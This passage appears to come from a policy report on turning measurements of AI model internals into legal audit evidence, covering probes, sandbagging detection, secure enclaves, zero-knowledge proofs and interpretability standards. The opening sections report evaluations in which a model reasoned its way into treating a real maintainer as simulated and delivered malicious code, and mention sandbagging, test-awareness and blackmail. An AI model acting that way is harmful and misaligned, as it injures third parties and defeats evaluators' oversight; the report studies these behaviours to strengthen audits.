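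Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favours conclusions that let it continue with its task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. The fact that all the invalid arguments supported the same conclusion is only limited evidence of motivated reasoning, because the maintainer was real and a model could reach that conclusion without invalid arguments. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence, since even less capable Anthropic models used fewer invalid arguments.

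The replay could not show where such a tendency came from. The researchers suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. They also acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the text does not show whether the model failed to consider the harm or considered it without writing it down.

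Measuring activations could help separate these two possibilities. A probe used during the attack to test whether the model treats the maintainer as real would give more direct evidence than the model's answer to a separate question. But the replay environment was simulated, so a probe result of "simulated" might mean that the model had correctly recognized this. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for a similar reason. In AISI's other simulated tests, that model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

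Those other tests were 100 invented hacking challenges, each giving the model an opportunity to attack an unrelated third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. AISI could not tell how much of this apparent improvement was real, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the lower rates.

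Anthropic could help resolve this disagreement by removing test-related directions from Mythos 5.1's activations in AISI's scenarios. It has already removed such directions from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then sometimes attempted blackmail. If Mythos 5.1's attack rate rose from 0.3% to near 60%, recognition of the test would explain much of the improvement. If the rate barely changed, better training would be a more likely explanation. The result would need careful interpretation, because removing those directions could also affect whether the model treats its targets as real, which is central to these scenarios.

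AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could study unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR so that a third party can check both analyses.

### Trade secrets, security and published evidence

The companies' reasons for limiting disclosure are plausible. Competitors could learn how a company trains its model by studying published excerpts of the model's reasoning. With HPIM, letting more people run the model could also have been dangerous. Both concerns apply to activations, which is one reason the EU's Code of Practice lets developers consider security when deciding what access evaluators need.

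But redactions can remove most of what a reader would need to judge a conclusion. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid revealing confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

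METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways.

Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. They could also tell good investigators from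 lenient ones, which is difficult when a report contains only a verdict.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full transparency impossible, and her own team published its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks anyone who reads the Hugging Face report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. Her view is fair for the sequence of events, which the report documents at length, but less so for the causes, because OpenAI removed some context about HPIM's training.

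When inspectors get deeper access, the public can also end up seeing a smaller share of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only a document, and their review was published without redactions. METR's November assessment drew on far more of Anthropic's internal data, but readers can't see most of the evidence that mattered.

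## Turning measurements of internals into evidence for a legal requirement

If a developer reports that a deception probe scored 0.97 on its model, a regulator still can't tell whether the developer has met a legal duty. The number doesn't show which duty it concerns, how often the probe is wrong about such models, or whether the company tested the model it sells. A measurement becomes legal evidence only as part of a chain:

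1. A legal clause sets the duty.
2. Someone turns the clause into a claim that a test could prove wrong.
3. The inspector chooses a method that can test the claim.
4. The developer gives the access that the method needs.
5. Trials on models with known faults show how often the method is wrong.
6. A record proves that the tested model is the one in use.
7. A report presents the result so that somebody else can check it.

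### One clause from start to finish

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. This requirement sets no numerical limit, so the inspector needs a more precise claim. Seth and Sankarapu suggest the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where the inspector can use examples the developer has not seen to decide whether X happened. "On these hacking challenges, the released version scores within ten percentage points of its real ability" comes much closer to this form than "the model never deceives evaluators".

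Nobody can observe a model's real ability directly, so the inspector has to estimate it. One method is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a correct answer and see how much its score rises. Honest models often improve too, so the inspector subtracts their average gain:

hidden ability ≈ (score after fine-tuning − score before) − average gain of honest models

If the score rises from 40% to 58% and honest models gain six points on average, the estimate is 18 minus 6, or 12 points, and the claim fails. The inspector could also remove the activation directions associated with tests, then run the challenges again.

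The second method requires permission to read and alter activations. Charnock and colleagues interpret "appropriate" access under the Code as one of three standards: best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They classify full access to activations as more innovative. A developer could therefore argue that the inspector is entitled only to limited access, since the Code sets the state of the art as the minimum for techniques. But Charnock and colleagues also think full access may be suitable when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation, as it could here. To argue for access, the inspector could also cite the Code's glossary, which lists measuring a model's ability to evade oversight among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

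The error rate is currently the weakest part of the evidence. In the UK sandbagging contest, fine-tuning on a correct answer exposed both sandbagging models, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%. Suppose a larger trial used 40 sandbagging models and 40 honest ones, and the method flagged 34 of the sandbagging models and four of the honest ones. If a regulator initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, a clean result would lower that to 1.8%. But the 95% ranges would still be wide, and at their pessimistic ends, with 70% detection and 24% false alarms, a clean result would lower it only to 4.2%.

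The inspector must then connect the result to the product. Fine-tuning changed one copy of the model, and removing directions changed how another behaved, so neither is exactly the model on sale. The record has to identify the original version and list every change. It may also have to cover several versions, because "model" in the Code means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least restricted and the most widely used.

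The duty concerns the quality of the techniques, so a clean result does not by itself show compliance. A developer that uses the best available methods and discovers sandbagging has met this duty better than one that tries a few prompts and finds nothing. The first developer must still take the discovery into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### Which requirements have a usable method

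| Requirement | Claim an inspector can test | Method | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Similar applicants from different groups get interviews at similar rates | Paired applications, with activations used to look for the cause | Yes, from outputs |
| Interpretable output | The explanation predicts how the decision changes when the input changes | Scores for each input's influence, checked by altering inputs | Partly, for systems with few named inputs |
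| No deception in tests | The model scores close to its real ability | Brief fine-tuning and removal of test-related directions | Partly, with uncertain error rates |
| Loss-of-control tendencies | The model does not resist oversight under stated conditions | Simulated tasks, probes and descriptions of activations | No, because the tools miss too many planted defects |
| Incident root cause | Removing the suspected cause prevents the incident | Replays with edited inputs, patching and searches of the training data | Partly, because tracing a fault to its training usually needs the developer's records |

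The requirement for interpretable output may not call for access to model internals. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) compared ten common explanation methods, none of which reads activations. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether the explanation includes only inputs that influenced the decision. They then weighted the properties by how strongly they judged each provision to require them: 1 for mandatory, 0.75 for preferable and 0.5 for partly required.

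SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, ranked first overall for each provision examined. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, it scored 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for simplicity, an average of 0.80. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking of the methods.

The ratings themselves are less well supported. ChatGPT produced the first set, and Sovrano and colleagues revised them all after reviewing the literature. They did not test the methods on a real high-risk system, and they warn that the scores are not proof of compliance. An organisation can use the ranking to choose a method, but it still has to check the explanations on its own system. For example, if SHAP gave the word "Calder" a high score in the screening company's model, someone could delete the word and see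 whether the decision changed.

### Reports that cite irrelevant evidence

A sound measurement is of little use if the report misinterprets it. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. A small language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and had to identify the issues in each passage, such as who owed a duty to whom, and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions, 600 in total.

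The passage and instructions stayed the same, and only the extra evidence changed. In one condition, the auditor received notes pointing to relevant sentences. In another, it received readings taken inside a second small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. These readings included SAE features and words extracted with the logit lens. A third condition combined the notes with the readings. In a fourth, the auditor received readings from a different passage without being told.

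Human reviewers wrote their own summaries of the passages without seeing the reports, then used those summaries to score 240 reports from these four conditions. The scores are averages on a scale of 1 to 5, and a lower score for misuse is better.

| Extra evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
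| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the auditor had internal readings instead of notes, it made 10.13 citations per report, up from 3.87, but the reports became less firmly grounded in the passage. Some of the increase was to be expected, because the auditor had about six times as many items to cite. The auditor cited almost as often, 9.65 times per report, when the readings came from another passage.

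Of the 60 reports based on the wrong readings, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the auditor had understood the passage but supported its conclusions with irrelevant evidence, and only three warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor seemed to cite SAE features because their labels were readable, since it cited 93.2% of the available features when they were relevant and 95.9% when they weren't.

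The experiment provides little evidence about whether internal access helps an auditor find a hidden objective. The task was to interpret a policy, and the answer was in the passage, so readings from a model that had read it could add little. Both models were small, and Yoo did not test human auditors. But the experiment provides a simple check for any audit that uses a language model to write its report. The auditor can swap in readings from another model and generate the report again. If the conclusions stay the same, the internal evidence probably didn't support them.

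### Proving which model the inspector tested

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single parameter in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If the hash in an audit report matches the hash of the file on the company's servers, the two models are identical. But the hash doesn't prove which model produced a particular answer. A provider could keep the audited file and serve customers a smaller or more heavily compressed model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this among other hidden changes.

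A secure enclave can connect the file to the answer. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement about which software the enclave is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this:

1. The auditor and regulator agree on the test code and questions.
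2. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a statement that identifies this software.
3. The developer and auditor check the signature, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
4. The enclave calculates their hashes, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. A signed record in a public log links that result to the hashes.
6. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they differ.

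The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the parameters from the auditor. In the prototype, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the difference from the graphics chip came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable graphics chip to cost as little as five times the normal price.

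The prototype also had to use a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The enclave can prove that the compressed version came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike. This matters even more for internal measurements, because compression also changes the activations.

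Few customers can use such a system yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offers enclave-protected use through its interface, although both companies sell enclave technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant current chip because its enclave is on the AI processor itself, but concludes that using enclaves for regulation still needs research and development. The necessary equipment may spread anyway because the Code already calls for developers to use enclaves, where appropriate, to protect unreleased models from theft.

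Enclaves also require everyone to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found ways to attack them. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that even a perfect enclave runs whatever code it receives. If the audit code contains a bad probe, the enclave will certify that probe's result.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its parameters, which works much like a hash. It can then prove that an answer came from those parameters without revealing them. The provider does most of the computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took almost 15 minutes, or about 0.39 seconds per token. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each would take four and a half days on one chip, which is manageable for an audit sample but too slow for a busy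 service.

Costs vary widely between systems and may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a result from a company called Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. The systems use different security levels and hardware, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much lighter check that reveals only the values along a path through the network:

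| For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model | Full zero-knowledge proof | Lighter check |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the provider | 388 seconds | Milliseconds |
| Time for the person checking | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |

The lighter check exposes some of the model's parameters, and a single check could miss a change elsewhere in the network.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover what happens after the model is built. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a trained model achieves a claimed result on chosen inputs. Creating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. A similar proof should be possible for a probe's score, because a full proof already accounts for every activation, and a linear probe adds only one multiplication per activation and a sum. The regulator could then be sure that the probe gave a certain score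 on the committed model, but would still need to know how often the probe is wrong.

### What formal proofs can cover

A formal proof of behaviour would establish much more than a zero-knowledge proof. It would show that every input within a certain range leads to an acceptable output. Such a proof is easy for a simple scoring formula. If the formula multiplies income by a weight of 0.3 and adds the other terms, an inspector who can read it can tell without testing that raising income by two units always raises the score by exactly 0.6.

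One approach for a neural network is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and 1 and a constant of −1. If the first input lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 2 and 4, the output must lie between 1.5 and 4.5. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, and the inspector can use the resulting range as an input to the next layer.

But the ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons always produce the same value, somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −3 to 3. After many layers, the final range may include every possible decision.

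More exact methods exist but need far more computation. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. They found that a better understanding of a model's internals led to tighter guarantees, so interpretability could eventually help with formal proofs of larger models.

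Language models are much larger, and it is hard to state precisely what to prove about them. "Adding the Calder line never changes the probability of an interview by more than one percentage point" is precise enough, but a proof would have to cover every possible application. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible applications of 1,000 tokens. "The model does not deceive its evaluators" can't be proved until someone defines deception mathematically. Formal proofs are therefore a realistic way to meet some requirements for scoring formulas and small networks, but not yet requirements about the hidden tendencies of large language models.

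### A 72-hour audit inside an enclave

Seth and Sankarapu want to test evidence from model internals in a voluntary pilot. They hope that by 2028 a developer could support a submission under Article 55 of the AI Act with a certificate from a 72-hour audit in an enclave. The certificate would state a probe's AUROC, the effect of an ablation and the enclave's hash.

The developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Alongside ordinary refusal rates, it would supply three pieces of internal evidence. An independent verifier would try to reproduce each one, and each would have to meet a minimum standard that neither party could lower:

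| Evidence | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| A probe that predicts whether a prompt will trigger the behaviour | AUROC of 0.95 on unseen cases |
| Removal of the components thought to cause refusals | A fall in the refusal rate of at least 1.5 standard deviations |
| A comparison of the model before and after safety training | Any increase in the signal |

The parties would fix the computing budget in advance, for instance at one day on an H100 chip, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results. Publishing failed reproductions is particularly valuable because developers would otherwise have an incentive to publish only their successes.

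The standards are weaker than they look. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means the probe catches only half of the cases it is meant to detect at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The ablation standard depends on how much the refusal rate normally varies. For a model that refuses 99% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a fall to 98.4% would meet the standard, though it would hardly show that the inspector had found the main cause of the refusals.

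The verifier would also follow the developer's published code. This can expose a false or careless report but can't correct a poor choice of probe or test cases. The 72 hours would be enough only because the verifier repeats existing measurements, whereas the Code's usual minimum of 20 business days also includes time to design the evaluation.

The pilot would not close the gap Seth and Sankarapu criticise most, which concerns hidden objectives. Their example is about refusals, which an inspector can observe directly. Their rules exclude claims that no test set can decide, probably including "this model has no hidden objective." They present the pilot mainly as a way to learn whether outsiders can reproduce evidence from model internals. They think probes and smaller patching experiments can already run in enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but describe full patching on models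 above 405 billion as aspirational.

They also respond to the objection that internal evidence could create the same false confidence as output tests. They would require three kinds of evidence, because all three are less likely to mislead in the same way. This is reasonable, but it offers less protection if all three depend on the same direction or examples. They accept that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the safety claims they ask developers to support.

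### Standards for interpretability research

Courts and regulators will find evidence from model internals hard to use as long as experts can examine the same model and disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

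Small choices can reverse a result. Suppose an inspector patches two components of the screening model and measures how much each patch raises the score for "yes" relative to "no" on two applications. Before patching, the "yes" score minus the "no" score is −5 for the first application and 0 for the second.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap, first application | +2 | 0 |
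| Change in the gap, second application | 0 | +1 |
| Average change in the gap | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | +2.0 points | +11.6 points |

Component A matters more than component B if the inspector measures scores, but less if the inspector measures probabilities. Neither measure is wrong, but an inspector who can choose between them after seeing the results can make either component look more important.

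Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would continuously review one another's experiments, post failed replications and develop shared guidelines. They initially suggest testing on random data instead of selected examples, running the method on a randomised model to check that it finds nothing, and confirming correlations by intervening in the model. They intend these as minimum standards and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. Regulators could adopt several of these checks immediately, because none depends on a particular tool.

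*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. It attributes interpretability's limited practical effect partly to simplified experiments and weak comparisons with simpler methods. The paper's standard would suit regulation. Before requiring a measurement, a regulator could state which result would delay a release or require a change to the model. If no result would change the regulator's decision, the measurement isn't worth the cost.

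### Whether the law should name a method

The case for keeping laws technology-neutral is that methods become outdated quickly. A law that required SAEs in 2024, for example, would now force developers to use them even for tasks where simpler probes work better. Buscemi and colleagues describe their scheme for checking compliance with the AI Act as technology-agnostic, and they expect the checks to change with new standards and techniques. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques is similarly neutral.

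A drawback of neutral wording is that the developer usually makes the first judgement about which method is good enough. A regulator could limit this freedom without naming a tool by requiring every developer to report its method's error rate on planted defects, the results of control experiments and the hash of the tested model. Developers could still use new methods, but a developer that chose a weak one would have to publish the evidence of its weakness.

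Naming a measure in law also gives developers a reason to optimise for it. Training a model to pass a required probe can make the probe unreliable, and choosing among versions can have a similar effect. Suppose a probe misses a certain defect 20% of the time, and a developer tests ten defective versions and releases one that passes. If the probe's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one version will pass. Inspectors can reduce this risk by building their own probes, keeping the test cases secret and requiring a record of every version the developer tested.

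Confidentiality makes some of these precautions harder. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access could learn how to bypass a model's safeguards, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. They suggest protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Seth and Sankarapu note that a technique for finding the components that make a model refuse requests could also help an attacker disable them.

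An enclave that releases only an overall score would protect most of this information but would also hide individual transcripts like those that exposed two of the saboteurs in Anthropic's trial. An enclave audit would therefore need to let a few trusted inspectors read selected transcripts, even if the public sees only the score.
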